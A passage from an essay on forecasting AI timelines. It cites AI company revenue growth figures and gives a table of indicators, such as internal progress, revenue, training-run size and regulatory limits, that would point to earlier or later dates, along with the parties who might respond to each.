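Revenue growth is an indicator that could rise or fall. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If Anthropic keeps up that pace, its share of the total will rise and combined growth will approach tenfold a year. If it can't, growth will slow and there will be less money for chips.

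The table suggests some indicators and who should pay most attention to each. The cut-offs are illustrative.

| Indicator | Sign of an earlier date | Sign of a later date | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress inside leading companies, including unreleased models | Still twice the earlier pace after another year, or faster | Back to the earlier pace, although AI does more of the research | Company boards and governments, by tightening or relaxing limits on AI research |
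| AI's performance on ordinary staff work | A model meets an employer's normal standard | Several new generations fail | Students and training programmes, by choosing shorter or longer training |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth near tenfold a year | Growth below threefold for two years | Funders, by spending faster or slower |
| Size of the largest training runs | Spending still grows tenfold every two years | Spending grows by only 20% a year | Research leaders, by moving people between quick projects and basic theory |
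| Limits on AI development | Talks fail and companies speed up | Governments enforce a shared limit | Policy advisers, by preparing for an emergency or for a long agreement |

No signal in the table is reliable alone. A financial crash could cut revenue while research continued, and a company could hide its fastest models. One surprising result can shorten timeline estimates overnight, but the evidence for longer timelines is mostly that something hasn't happened, which people easily overlook. A trigger point for later dates therefore needs a deadline. The charity in the example should schedule a review for a year from now. If the signal hasn't appeared by then, the charity should lower its estimate to 11% and keep teaching students.
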